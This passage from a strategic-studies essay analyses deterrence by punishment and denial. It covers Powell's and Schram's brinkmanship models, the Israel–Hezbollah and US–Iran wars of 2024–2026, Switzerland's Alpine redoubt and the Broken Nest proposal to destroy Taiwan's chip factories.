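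A law that North Korea adopted in September 2022 allows it to use nuclear weapons first if it judges that an attack on its leaders or nuclear forces is imminent. The law also calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the system of command. This provision is close to removing the choice of whether to retaliate, and carries the same risk of mistakes. It is aimed at American and South Korean plans to kill the leadership early in a war. North Korean leaders are likely to cite Iran, which Israel and the United States attacked in 2025 before it had a bomb, as a reason to keep their own nuclear weapons.

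### Why a strong state uses only some of its strength

The United States could have used far more force against North Korea than a bloody nose strike required, and the Soviet Union could have done much more to China than fight over an island. Robert Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) offers an explanation for this restraint. Earlier models of brinkmanship mostly left out the balance of military power. In them, the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war won, whatever the size of its army. In Powell's model, the challenger first decides how much conventional force to use. More force gives it a better chance of winning if the war stays conventional, but also makes nuclear war more likely.

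The earlier numbers can illustrate this. The prize is worth 10 to the stronger side, and a nuclear war would cost it 200.

| Force used | Chance of winning a conventional war | Risk of nuclear war | Expected gain | Expected nuclear loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 0.1% | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Medium | 60% | 0.5% | 6.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Large | 90% | 3% | 8.7 | 6.0 | 2.7 |

If the stronger side is a challenger known to be the more resolved of the two, it should use as much force as it can when there are no nuclear weapons. With nuclear weapons, it does best by stopping at the medium level. Going from small to medium force adds about 3 to its expected gain and less than 1 to its expected loss, but going from medium to large adds slightly less than 3 to the gain and 5 to the loss. These results come from the Saltzman Institute's *Nuclear Brinkmanship and Military Power* (2012),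 a summary of a lecture in which Powell presented an earlier version of this analysis.

A weaker side defending itself is often more resolved than the stronger side, which gives the stronger side another reason to limit its force. In the earlier example, the stronger side would accept a nuclear risk of up to 5 percent and the weaker side up to 10 percent. Suppose a medium attack creates enough confusion for the weaker side to raise the risk to 4 percent, for example by dispersing its missiles and giving local commanders control of them. The stronger side would accept that risk. But a large attack might let the weaker side raise the risk to 8 percent, and the stronger side would then have to back down. Using less force keeps the crisis stable enough that the weaker side can't raise the risk beyond what the stronger side will accept.

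In the model, the challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolved side. If both sides know who is more resolved, there is no contest of resolve, because the less resolved side knows it would lose. The dangerous crises come from uncertainty, when a challenger uses a lot of force because it wrongly expects the defender to give way.

India's behavior in 1999 fits this well. Pakistani troops had occupied mountain posts near the town of Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. Each country had about eight nuclear warheads. India had the stronger army but ordered its soldiers and aircraft not to cross the line, even though this meant attacking uphill against prepared positions. India retook the most important heights by early July, and Pakistan agreed to withdraw. But force limited enough to be safe often achieves little. *Threading the Needle*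 found 13 demands in nuclear crises that relied at least partly on threats of limited conventional success, and only five worked.

In Korea, it is especially hard to find a limited strike that would still be useful. A strike on one or two sites would leave most of the North Korean arsenal intact. To destroy more of it, the United States would have to attack missile bases, air defenses and command posts across the country, and to Kim this would look like the start of an invasion. The 2022 law makes a larger strike even riskier, because an attack on command posts is supposed to trigger a nuclear strike automatically.

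Powell finds that a steeper trade-off makes large wars less likely but small ones more likely. North Korea's record is consistent with that. In 2010 a South Korean warship sank, and international investigators concluded that North Korea had torpedoed it. Later that year North Korea shelled the island of Yeonpyeong. South Korea's military response was limited both times. But North Korea had sent commandos to kill the South Korean president in 1968, long before it had a bomb, so nuclear weapons may not have made much difference to its willingness to take such risks.

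*Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* challenges Powell's assumption that more force means more risk. Its author, Peter Schram, argues that nuclear accidents and misunderstandings become more likely the longer a war lasts, and that evenly matched armies fight the longest. If q is one side's chance of winning a conventional war, Schram's model gives the chance that the war ends in a nuclear exchange as

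n / (n + α / (q × (1 − q)))

where n is the rate at which nuclear accidents occur and α sets how quickly wars end by conventional means. If n is one-fifth of α, the risk is 4.8 percent in an even fight and 1.8 percent when one side has a 90 percent chance of winning. Overwhelming force can therefore be safer than moderate force. Schram thinks this helps explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so quickly, when Powell's model would have predicted more restraint.

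Schram's argument applies to disputes in which the stakes are too low for either side to start a nuclear war deliberately. Hungary was not worth a nuclear war to the United States. An overwhelming attack on North Korea would threaten the survival of its government, and Kim might then use nuclear weapons on purpose. A quick victory would leave less time for accidents, but Kim would also have less time to decide whether to fire his missiles before he lost them.

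## Hezbollah and Iran: threats that did not prevent attack

The United States held back from attacking North Korea, but Israel attacked Hezbollah in 2024, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran in 2025 and again in 2026. Hezbollah is a Lebanese political party and armed movement that Iran funds and supplies. Neither Hezbollah nor Iran had nuclear weapons, but both had spent decades acquiring ways to hurt a stronger enemy. Israeli and American officials had long considered attacking either very dangerous.

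### Hezbollah's rockets and the quiet after 2006

In July 2006 Hezbollah captured two Israeli soldiers near the border, and Israel went to war. Hezbollah fired roughly 4,000 of its estimated 15,000 rockets and missiles in five weeks and killed 46 Israeli civilians, according to Long War Journal's *A greatly expanded arsenal means this is not the Hezbollah of 2006*. Israeli attacks killed more than 1,000 people in Lebanon. Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said afterward that he would not have ordered the raid if he had known where it would lead.

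The two sides then avoided another war for 17 years. Sobelman, in *Learning to Deter*, attributes the first decade of quiet partly to how carefully each side communicated its abilities and resolve to the other. He thinks a weak actor can deter a stronger one by making itself less vulnerable and its opponent more so. The National Interest's *Deterrence Has Kept Hezbollah and Israel At Bay for 10 Years* adds that Hezbollah concluded from the 2006 war that weapons alone do not deter. Nasrallah therefore told Israelis what Hezbollah could hit. In 2016 he said rockets striking the ammonia tanks in Haifa would have the effect of a nuclear bomb.

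In the 2010s Israel repeatedly bombed weapons on their way to Hezbollah through Syria but seldom struck inside Lebanon, which suggests Hezbollah's threats had some effect. But Hezbollah also feared Israel, and neither side had much to gain from another war.

By 2024 Hezbollah had about 150,000 rockets and missiles, ten times as many as in 2006. A study at Israel's Reichman University, with contributions from more than 100 senior officials, predicted 2,500 to 3,000 launches a day (CTech, *'Fire and blood'*). Boaz Ganor, who led the study, expected the bombardment to last about 21 days (The Jewish Chronicle). The Israeli research institute INSS (2024) warned of massive fatalities and of barrages that could overwhelm Israel's air defenses. Long War Journal's *Breaking down Hezbollah's rocket strategy* (2024) cited estimates that interceptors for Iron Dome, which shoots down short-range rockets,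 would run out within days.

Forecasts of deaths varied widely. The Jewish Chronicle reported the Reichman study under a headline about tens of thousands of Israeli deaths. Naharnet's *Thousands of rockets daily*, citing an Israeli newspaper, reported that Israeli officials expected about 500 civilian deaths in a different scenario. If Hezbollah had fired 3,000 rockets a day for 21 days, or 63,000 in total, and killed as many civilians per rocket as in 2006, about 720 civilians would have died. Iron Dome would have lowered that number, and Hezbollah's newer precision missiles would have raised it. A few of those missiles hitting power stations might have done more harm than thousands of rockets.

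### How Israel dismantled the threat

Hezbollah began firing at Israel on October 8, 2023, the day after Hamas attacked from Gaza. It meant to support Hamas without starting a full-scale war. In the first year it launched more than 8,800 rockets, missiles and drones, and Israel carried out more than 8,000 strikes, according to the United States Institute of Peace's *Hezbollah-Israel Attacks & Arsenals*. That is about 24 launches a day, less than a hundredth of what Reichman's experts expected in a full war. But about 60,000 Israelis had to leave their homes near the border. In September 2024 the Israeli government made their return an official aim of the war, so Israel had more to gain from attacking.

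According to USIP, Nasrallah said in June 2024 that Hezbollah had used only "a portion" of its weapons. Holding back the rest made sense while he hoped to prevent a full-scale war, but it left most of the arsenal in place for Israel to attack.

Israel escalated in steps. In July it killed Fuad Shukr, Hezbollah's top military commander, in Beirut. On August 25 about 100 Israeli aircraft bombed rocket launchers shortly before Hezbollah began its reprisal. On September 17 thousands of Hezbollah's pagers exploded, and its handheld radios exploded the next day. Hezbollah had bought the pagers because it feared Israel could track mobile phones, but Israeli intelligence had secretly arranged to supply them with explosives inside. On September 20 an airstrike killed commanders of Hezbollah's elite force, and three days later Israel began bombing launchers and weapons stores across Lebanon.

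On September 27 Israel bombed Nasrallah's bunker and killed him. Lawfare reports that the speed of the campaign surprised many researchers, because Hezbollah had a reputation for tight security. Israel had evidently learned where its commanders met, how they communicated and where they kept many of their weapons.

Hezbollah never fired the huge barrages in the Reichman forecast. On September 23, the first day of the main air campaign, it fired about 250 rockets and missiles, according to The National (2024). Ynet's *Hezbollah rebuilds for next war with Israel* cites military data showing that the group never launched more than 230 rockets in one day. The two counts differ slightly, but both are at most a tenth of the forecast. Hezbollah's attacks killed about 45 civilians in Israel in the nearly 14 months before the November 2024 ceasefire, roughly as many as in the five-week war of 2006.

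Yoav Gallant, Israel's defense minister, estimated in late October that Hezbollah had about 20 percent of its rockets and missiles left. If it started with 150,000, it still had 30,000, enough to fire 200 a day for five months. But Ynet reports that Hezbollah struggled to move rockets from storage to launchers while Israeli aircraft destroyed launchers before they could fire. Israel needed only to make Hezbollah's use of its remaining weapons too slow and disorganized to do the expected damage, an outcome the earlier formula omits because it treats a disarming strike as either succeeding or failing.

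Israel also escalated gradually, as in salami tactics, which made it hard for Hezbollah to decide when to respond with full force. Avenging one commander, or perhaps even the pager attack, was not worth a war that might destroy much of Lebanon. By the time Israel had clearly begun a major war, Hezbollah had lost many of the people who would have organized a full response.

Destroying those means also gave Israel less lasting safety than it first seemed to. Hezbollah returned to war in March 2026, after the attack on Iran. Late that month it fired about 500 times in one day, according to Ynet's *Despite early Israeli and US claims, Iran and Hezbollah intensify fire*, though that count may include fire at Israeli troops inside Lebanon. In April the Israeli military admitted that it had overestimated the damage to Hezbollah, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF admits Israel overestimated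 damage to Hezbollah*. Shafaq News' *Israeli military assesses Hezbollah can sustain fire for up to two months* (2026) gives an Israeli estimate that Hezbollah still had 8,000 to 10,000 rockets.

### Iran's limited replies

Iran had several ways to punish an attacker. General Kenneth McKenzie, who then commanded American forces in the Middle East, told the Senate in 2022 that Iran had more than 3,000 ballistic missiles. Iran also armed Hezbollah, the Houthi movement in Yemen, and militias in Iraq, and expected an attacker to worry about fighting them all. It could also threaten ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the passage at the mouth of the Persian Gulf that carries about a fifth of the world's oil and gas. Before 2026, Iran harassed and sometimes intercepted ships there but never tried to take control of the strait, according to Baird Maritime.

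Iran used these means cautiously. After the United States killed General Qasem Soleimani in January 2020, Iran fired missiles at an American base in Iraq but gave enough warning that nobody died. In April 2024, after Israel bombed an Iranian consular building in Damascus, Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel. Israel had days to prepare and, with its allies' help, shot down nearly all of them. In October, after the deaths of Nasrallah and a Hamas leader, Iran fired about 200 ballistic missiles. More got through, but they killed only one person, a Palestinian in the West Bank. Israel responded by destroying some of Iran's best air defenses.

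On June 13, 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and commanders. Hezbollah did not join the war. In twelve days, Iranian missiles killed 32 civilians and an off-duty soldier in Israel, while more than 1,000 people died in Iran. Israel said it had destroyed more than 200 Iranian missile launchers. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on June 22. Iran's parliament supported closing the Strait of Hormuz, but the government did not close it. On June 23, Iran fired 14 missiles at an American base in Qatar after giving advance warning. President Trump publicly thanked Iran for the notice, and a ceasefire followed.

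Each of these replies probably made sense for Iran, which would have suffered far more in a larger war. But together they gave the United States and Israel reason to expect little damage from the next attack. Suppose American officials had once thought Iran had a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of damage, for an expected loss of 20. If five years of small replies lowered their estimate to 5 percent, the expected loss would have fallen to 5, even though Iran still had most of its missiles and could still close the strait.

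### Close to a bomb but without one

Iran's nuclear program gave its enemies a strong motive for a preventive attack. A 2015 agreement had limited Iran to enriching uranium to 3.67 percent, but the United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran then gradually stopped complying. In a paper for the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, Sogol Edriss Abadi notes that by mid-2025 Iran had over 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. No other Non-Proliferation Treaty member without nuclear weapons had enriched uranium to that level. Under the agreement, Iran would have needed about a year to make enough material for a bomb, but by 2025 it needed much less.

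The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programs, considers roughly 42 kilograms of such uranium enough for one bomb if enriched further, and Iran had enough for about nine. On June 12, 2025, the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, though it had been preparing for months.

Being close to a bomb was a bad position for deterrence because it gave Israel more reason to attack without giving Iran a weapon to retaliate with. Abadi describes how Iran also warned that it might leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty if Britain, France and Germany restored United Nations sanctions. The three countries restored them anyway in 2025.

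The preventive motive is hard to separate from the loss of Iran's allies. Suppose setting back the nuclear program is worth 10 to Israel, and Iran's own missiles would bring an expected loss of 5. A strong Hezbollah would add 10 to that loss, and the preventive motive, when present, adds 10 to the gain.

| Situation | Gain from attacking | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Hezbollah, no preventive motive | 10 | 15 | Deterrence holds |
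| Weak Hezbollah, no preventive motive | 10 | 5 | Deterrence fails |
| Strong Hezbollah, preventive motive | 20 | 15 | Deterrence fails |
| Weak Hezbollah, preventive motive | 20 | 5 | Deterrence fails |

With these numbers, either change would have been enough, so we can't tell from the attack alone which one mattered. The timing suggests the loss of Hezbollah was important. Iran had been enriching uranium to 60 percent since 2021, and Israel did not attack the program openly until Hezbollah had collapsed. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations in November 2024, soon after Nasrallah's death, because he expected Iran to rush for a bomb once its allies were too weak to protect it. If that was his reason, Hezbollah's defeat made attacking Iran more urgent as well as safer.

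The preventive motive explains the 2025 attack better than the one in 2026. Max Boot, a historian at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote that Iran was not believed to have enriched any uranium after June 2025. Trump said in February 2026 that Iran had restarted its nuclear program and was developing missiles that could hit the United States, but American intelligence agencies thought such missiles were many years away. His government also wanted to bring down the Iranian regime. By then, American officials had seen Iran respond to the bombing of its nuclear sites by firing 14 missiles, with advance warning.

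### The war of 2026

On February 28, 2026, while nuclear talks were still going on, the United States and Israel bombed targets across Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated on a much larger scale than before. It attacked Israel, American bases and the Gulf states that hosted them, and stopped most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Bradford (2026) points out in *Iran’s Sea Control Does Much More than “Close” the Strait of Hormuz* that Iran also attacked ships throughout the Persian Gulf and into the Gulf of Oman, which gave it control over movement across a wide area.

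Iran's restraint in 2024 and 2025 was a poor guide to what it would do in 2026, when its enemies were trying to overthrow its government. Earlier, it could limit its reply and hope to survive, but now it had much less to lose by escalating. North Korea's nuclear threat is also most believable when its enemies are trying to overthrow its government.

The attackers also failed to disarm Iran. On the tenth day of the war, Trump said Iran had at most 10 percent of its missile capability left. About two weeks later, Ynet found that Iran and Hezbollah were firing more. The Times of Israel cited American intelligence that Iranian crews were digging out bombed missile bunkers and returning them to use within hours. In the strait, Iran did not need many weapons, because a few drones or mines could keep shipowners away.

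Boot's *Was It Worth It?* collects estimates of the war's toll up to mid-June. Thirteen American troops had died, as had 26 people in Israel and more than 3,375 in Iran. The war had cost American consumers and taxpayers about $132 billion, mostly through higher fuel prices. The United States had used more than half of its prewar stock of Patriot air-defense missiles, and 42 of its aircraft had been lost or damaged.

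For the United States, $132 billion is less than half a percent of annual economic output. Other countries suffered more. Boot cites an estimate of $58 billion in damage to the Gulf states and notes that poorer countries were also hit harder than the United States. The World Bank cut its global growth forecast to 2.5 percent. India, Pakistan and Malaysia tried to arrange passage for ships directly with Tehran, according to Chatham House's *The next Strait of Hormuz crisis could be even worse* (2026).

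Hurting third countries can put pressure on an attacker that cares about them or needs their help, but it can also create new enemies. The Irish Times' *More trouble in the Strait* (2026) reported that by the end of June, Washington's Gulf allies had lost faith in its security guarantee, which gave Iran an advantage. But Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Bahrain had also attacked Iran in response to strikes on their territory.

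### Whether the costs led to restraint

The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire on April 8, after nearly six weeks of fighting. Talks failed a few days later, and the United States blockaded Iranian ports. On June 17 Trump signed an agreement that waived sanctions on Iranian oil at once, while Iran was to dilute its highly enriched uranium. WPLG's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) called the waiver a major American concession. Boot thinks the United States accepted the terms largely to get the strait reopened, and that its closure forced Trump to stop without achieving his main aims.

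The agreement supports the view that Iran's retaliation led to some restraint, because the United States had gone to war to overthrow the government in Tehran and then offered it money and sanctions relief. But the restraint was brief. In CSIS's *What a Fragile U.S.-Iran Ceasefire Means for Energy and Beyond*, Raad Alkadiri called the deal an extended ceasefire rather than a peace settlement, and said it depended on American politics and on Israel's willingness to keep to a regional truce.

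It collapsed on July 8, after Iran attacked commercial ships. American officials blamed a rogue faction of Iranian hard-liners, according to Arab News' *US demands Iran publicly state that Strait of Hormuz is open* (2026). Raufoglu's *US Launches Fresh Strikes On Iran After Tehran Closes Strait Of Hormuz* reported that Iran declared the strait closed again and that the United States launched another wave of strikes on July 12.

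If the American account is right, Iran's own strategy made it harder for the government to promise that attacks would stop. Iran had given local commanders wide freedom to act so that they could keep fighting if Israel or the United States killed their leaders. This made retaliation more certain, but the United States had less reason to hold back if Iranian forces might attack ships whether or not it did.

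By August, Washington was relying more on sanctions, which an Iranian official called "all-out economic war" (Hafezi, Choukeir and Abouhassira, 2026, *Qatar PM pursues mediation in Tehran as US ramps up 'economic war'*). Naharnet's *Trump, Vance signal progress in talks with Iran to avert renewed war* (2026) reported that hopes of a settlement pushed oil prices down by more than 7 percent on November 2, the day before the American midterm elections. Trump's Republican Party then lost control of Congress, and many commentators partly blamed the war. No settlement followed, and Outlook India's *Iran War Stalemate* (2026) described talks as frozen by mid-November, with Gulf states and Indian sailors among those harmed by the delay.

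In early December Iran was refusing to reopen the strait until the United States met seven conditions, and tankers were still coming under attack. American forces had turned back at least 163 vessels in their blockade and were destroying Iranian mine-laying drones, but they had not resumed large-scale bombing. They said they had guided more than 4,000 commercial ships carrying 2 billion barrels of oil out of the Gulf, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. That is roughly 100 days of traffic at the prewar rate of about 20 million barrels a day. Iran could still disrupt the trade but could no longer stop most of it. PBS News' *Iran says war with U.S. remains volatile* (2026) reported on December 5 that the war still had no end in sight.

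The prospect of losses from more fighting was probably one reason the United States was not bombing on the earlier scale in December. But Trump also argued that the blockade was damaging Iran's economy so effectively that he needed neither new attacks nor a deal. The escorts made it easier for him to wait while the blockade increased the pressure on Tehran. Iran's threat therefore only partly explains American restraint, because the United States had also found a way to hurt Iran with fewer losses of its own.

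Several analysts think Iranian deterrence did not fail entirely. Time (2026) argued in March that control of the Strait of Hormuz was cheaper and in many ways more devastating than a nuclear bomb. Ynet's *Ceasefire?* suggested that Iran could now claim to have shown the world that further pressure would have much worse consequences. Juneau (2026) takes a middle position in *Iran and the new Persian Gulf equilibrium*. He says Iran's allied groups failed to deter Israel and the United States, but he expects Tehran to rebuild its deterrence around the danger it poses to the strait and the Gulf states.

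Juneau's distinction fits the evidence best. Before 2026, an attacker could doubt that Iran would close the strait, since it had often threatened to and never had. That doubt is gone, and an American president considering another large attack will have to expect higher oil prices. But Iran demonstrated this too late to prevent the war. The demonstration also gave other countries reason to build pipelines around the strait and practice escorting ships through it, so the threat may weaken with time.

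The threat to shipping also has much less effect on Israel, which has the strongest motive to attack Iran's nuclear program. Most of the economic damage falls on other countries, and Iranian missiles have killed far fewer people in Israel than Israeli planners once feared Hezbollah alone would kill. In early December, with the strait still contested, Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes on Iran after forming a new government.

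## Switzerland and Taiwan: threatening to destroy the prize

A weaker side can also prepare to destroy whatever makes it worth conquering. Unlike Hezbollah and Iran, it then doesn't need weapons that can reach its enemy or the shipping its enemy depends on. During the Second World War, Germany apparently believed that Switzerland would respond to an invasion by blowing up the railway tunnels between Germany and Italy. In 2021 two American scholars proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own chip factories if China attacked.

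In the basic condition, p × D > V, a threat of this kind leaves the damage to the attacker unchanged and lowers V, the value of the prize. Let L be the part of the prize that the weaker side can destroy, and d the chance, in the stronger side's eyes, that it would do so. Deterrence then holds when

p × D > V − d × L

Suppose the prize is worth 10 and the weaker side can do only 5 in damage, with an 80 percent chance of doing it. The attacker's expected loss is 4 in every row of this table.

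| Situation | L | d | Expected value of the prize | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparations to destroy anything | 0 | – | 10 | Deterrence fails |
| Most of the prize at risk, destruction likely | 8 | 0.9 | 2.8 | Deterrence holds |
| Most of the prize at risk, destruction doubtful | 8 | 0.5 | 6 | Deterrence fails |
| Little of the prize at risk, destruction certain | 3 | 1 | 7 | Deterrence fails |

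With 8 of the 10 at risk, d has to be above 75 percent. In the earlier nuclear example, a 5 percent chance of retaliation was enough because the damage was 20 times the value of the prize. Destroying the prize can't do more damage than the prize is worth, so the threat deters only if the attacker thinks it will probably be carried out.

### The Alpine redoubt

After France fell in June 1940, the Axis powers and the territory they controlled surrounded Switzerland. General Henri Guisan, who commanded the Swiss army, moved most of his troops into the Alps, where fortresses at Sargans, the Gotthard and Saint-Maurice guarded a stronghold called the redoubt. The troops left near the border were only supposed to delay an invader. The plan gave up the lowlands to the north, where most of the country's people and industry were.

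The best-known study of the period is *Switzerland, National Socialism and the Second World War* (2002), by the Independent Commission of Experts (the Bergier Commission), which the Swiss government appointed in 1996. The commission reports that the number of soldiers on duty fell from about 450,000 in July 1940 to 150,000 in October, as men went back to work. A Swiss colonel thought a single German tank regiment could have advanced on Bern, and the commission says he was probably right.

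Switzerland's Alpine redoubt protected the mountain railways. An invader might have taken Bern and Zurich within days, but would have had to fight for the Gotthard line, giving the defenders time to wreck it.

The German army began planning an invasion of Switzerland on June 25, 1940. By October it had a fourth draft, called Operation Tannenbaum. The plan used 11 German divisions and about 15 Italian divisions attacking from the south, or 300,000 to 500,000 men in total. Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, wanted a feint in the Jura mountains to draw the Swiss army forward so that other troops could cut it off from behind. That would have been much harder once the Swiss were in the Alps.

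The planners do not seem to have worried much about resistance. The planner who wrote the first draft thought Switzerland might accept an ultimatum, and a German study that October also assumed a quick surrender. The Independent Commission of Experts thinks this assumption may well have been wrong, but Swiss morale was low. According to a Swiss report from August 1940, three-quarters of the troops no longer believed they would be ordered to fight.

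### What the tunnels carried

Italy mined only about a fifth of the coal it needed. Until the summer of 1940, three-quarters of its coal imports came by sea, but then the British blockade forced them onto the railways. Much of this coal went through the Gotthard tunnel, which took up to 30 trains a day, and the Simplon tunnel farther west, which took about 12.

| Year | German coal sent to Italy through Switzerland (million tons) | Share of Italy's coal imports |
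|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 1.4 | 12% |
| 1940 | 4.8 | 35% |
| 1941 | 5.8 | 51% |
| 1943 | 3.3 | 54% |
| 1944 | 2.5 | 62% |

Germany sent most troops and weapons through Austria on the single-track Brenner Pass railway, which Allied aircraft often bombed. Sending coal through Switzerland left more room on that line for military trains. After occupying northern Italy in 1943, Germany also sent plundered machinery and raw materials north through Switzerland by train. German officials told the Swiss several times that this transit mattered more to them than Swiss weapons or electricity.

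Preparing the tunnels for demolition was expensive and put rail traffic at risk, and the railway lobby opposed it. By the summer of 1942, the Swiss had only partly mined them. But the Independent Commission of Experts finds that the Germans were apparently convinced from 1940 that the charges were in place. This mistaken belief could still deter them, as could the exaggerated estimates of North Korea's artillery in that case.

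Germany could also use the tunnels without invading, which made an attack less attractive. Suppose control of Switzerland was worth 10 to Germany, with the railways accounting for 6 and everything else for 4. Germany could already use the railways, so invading and capturing them intact would have added only the other 4. If the Swiss destroyed the tunnels, Germany would have gained 4 and lost 6, a net loss of 2 before counting casualties. If Switzerland had closed the lines to German coal, Germany could have gained the full 10 by invading.

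Swiss officials later defended the transit policy by saying that free passage had made an attack on the railways unnecessary. They probably had not planned it so carefully. Switzerland never used the coal trains as a bargaining tool in trade talks with Germany, and for years it barely inspected the wagons' contents.

### Why Germany did not invade

Historians still don't know why Hitler never ordered the invasion. The simplest explanation is that he had more important wars to fight. Germany was fighting Britain in the summer of 1940, and in September Hitler turned his attention east. He invaded the Balkans in April 1941 and the Soviet Union in June. The Independent Commission of Experts concludes that Switzerland escaped chiefly because of Allied fighting and good luck.

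Switzerland was also useful to Germany as an independent country. Almost four-fifths of the gold that Germany's central bank shipped abroad went through Switzerland, and the Swiss National Bank bought about 1.2 billion francs' worth. Much of the gold was stolen. Few countries would accept German currency, so Germany used Swiss francs to buy tungsten, manganese and other materials for its arms industry. In late 1940 the vice president of Germany's central bank reportedly said that the convertible franc was "a reason for leaving Switzerland free". Occupation would probably have ended this arrangement, because neutral sellers would have had less reason to trust the franc.

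After the war, the Swiss National Bank's directors said that their gold purchases had protected the country. The commission accepts that the purchases may have had this effect but doubts that protection was the main motive. According to the Swiss magazine Migros Magazin (2021), at least one leader, foreign minister Marcel Pilet-Golaz, did think this way. He saw that the redoubt was not yet ready and that paying was the only way left to keep Germany at a distance.

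The commission's report gives finance prominence partly because the government had asked mainly about assets and trade. The commission looked at deterrence only in connection with gold and the railways, and some critics think it neglected the army. Fort de Chillon's *History & references*, a page by a museum in a former Swiss fortress, says it never discussed the military threat, but the report covers both the redoubt and the German plans.

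The danger of a German invasion was greatest in the second half of 1940, when the redoubt was unfinished and the tunnels were not mined. Germany's other plans and its trade with Switzerland explain why it did not invade in those months better than the redoubt does. In August 1940 the two countries signed an agreement that gave Germany 150 million francs in credit. The threat to the tunnels probably mattered more from 1943, when Germany was fighting in Italy and the Brenner line was overloaded. The commission warns against underestimating this threat, though it gives more weight to other Swiss policies.

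### The Broken Nest proposal

McKinney and Harris argued in *Broken Nest* (2021) that China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with navy connections had told them that China aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. They therefore looked for a threat that did not depend on American willingness to fight China. The title comes from a Chinese proverb that no eggs stay whole beneath a broken nest.

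The 2021 paper "Broken Nest: Deterring China from Invading Taiwan" proposed that Taiwan prepare to destroy the factories of the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the leading maker of advanced computer chips. In 2020 China produced only 6 percent of the chips it used, and TSMC was its most important supplier. An automatic mechanism could destroy the factories once an invasion was confirmed, and the United States and its allies would plan to evacuate TSMC's engineers. Taiwan could also announce plans to fire missiles at chip plants in mainland China. The paper cites Sweden as a precedent, because Sweden threatened to wreck the iron mines that Germany relied on during the Second World War.

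The plan would work largely by punishing China. An invasion would deprive China of chips it was already buying, so demolition would raise D as well as lower V. McKinney and Harris would add economic sanctions and guerrilla resistance. They also suggest the United States could signal that an invasion would free Japan, South Korea and Australia to build nuclear weapons. They accept that none of these threats would be enough on its own.

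They also want to make waiting easier for China by having the United States state clearly that it has no plans to support Taiwanese statehood. If Chinese leaders think Taiwan is drifting toward permanent independence, they have a motive to attack before that happens.

### Objections to destroying the factories

China claimed Taiwan decades before the island had an advanced chip industry. An article from Defense Priorities, an American research institute, notes how highly Chinese leaders value capturing the island and cites an analyst who described a war over Taiwan as a fight for "modern China's soul". If chips are only a small part of the prize, the case resembles the last row of the table, where even certain destruction fails to deter.

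McKinney and Harris reply that China also wants economic growth and stability at home, and that the Communist Party has set modernization goals for 2035 and 2049. They quote Mao Zedong telling Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, in 1975 that Taiwan was "not wantable" at the time. But China could not have taken Taiwan then, so Mao had good reason to sound patient. McKinney and Harris concede that China might one day invade regardless of the cost.

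The plan would also ruin much of Taiwan's economy. McKinney and Harris answer that a war between China and the United States would be far worse for the Taiwanese, and that a believable threat would never have to be carried out. But once an invasion had begun, Taiwan would face the same credibility problem as a weak nuclear state. If it was losing, destroying the factories would not prevent defeat, and China could offer its leaders generous terms to keep them intact.

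An automatic mechanism would remove that choice, but it could go off by mistake. China could also avoid triggering it by blockading Taiwan or seizing a small outlying island, since neither is clearly an invasion.

The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* argues that destroying Taiwan's chip factories would help China, because Taiwan's military needs advanced chips for its missiles. This matters mostly in a long war, because in a short one Taiwan would fight with missiles it had already built. The article argues for a chip embargo against China instead. An embargo would spare the factories and could end if China withdrew, but allied governments would have to maintain it after an invasion, at a cost to their own companies.

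Demolishing TSMC's factories would also hurt Taiwan's allies, because businesses around the world depend on the company's chips. Taiwan would be cutting off their supply just when it most needed their governments' help.

Destroying Taiwan's chip factories to keep them from China may be unnecessary. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the factories inoperable because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers for materials, software and repairs. If he was right, China could not expect to capture a working chip industry even if nobody sabotaged the factories.

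The argument continued after 2021. *Broken Nest China and Taiwan Part 2*, a US Army War College podcast episode, mentions that the analyst Eric Chan disagreed with the authors on many points. By 2024 the authors had written a longer study, *Deterrence Gap*, and in ChinaTalk's *Deterring a Taiwan Invasion* they discussed why deterrence in the Taiwan Strait was decaying.

### How AI has changed the threat

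TSMC makes most of the chips used to train and run leading AI models, including Nvidia's. Destroying its factories would therefore do more damage than it would have in 2021, but China would bear less of the added damage than the United States. Since 2022, American export controls have limited China's access to the most advanced AI chips, while American companies have become much more dependent on these chips. This dependence is also why some writers see chip supply as a way to pressure an AI leader.

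Destroying the factories might even appeal to a Chinese government worried about falling behind in AI. In the last row of the table, demolition lowers the prize from 10 to 7. If crippling American AI companies were worth 5 to China, the prize would rise to 12, though losing the other chips it buys from Taiwan would still hurt China. French strategists had counted on the Soviet Union's fear of its main rival, but carrying out this threat might cripple China's rival. China is not known to reason this way, but the possibility is a serious weakness in the proposal.

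Much of the policy debate in 2025 and 2026 was about where to make the chips. TSMC announced in March 2025 that it would invest another $100 billion in the United States. That September, the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested that the United States make half of the chips it needs, but Taiwan's government rejected the split. A trade agreement in January 2026 called for Taiwanese companies to invest at least $250 billion in the United States.

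As more chip production moves to the United States, an invasion of Taiwan would do less harm to the American economy. Demolishing Taiwan's chip plants would then do less harm to the island's main protector, but the United States might also have less reason to defend it.

### When a self-inflicted loss is believable

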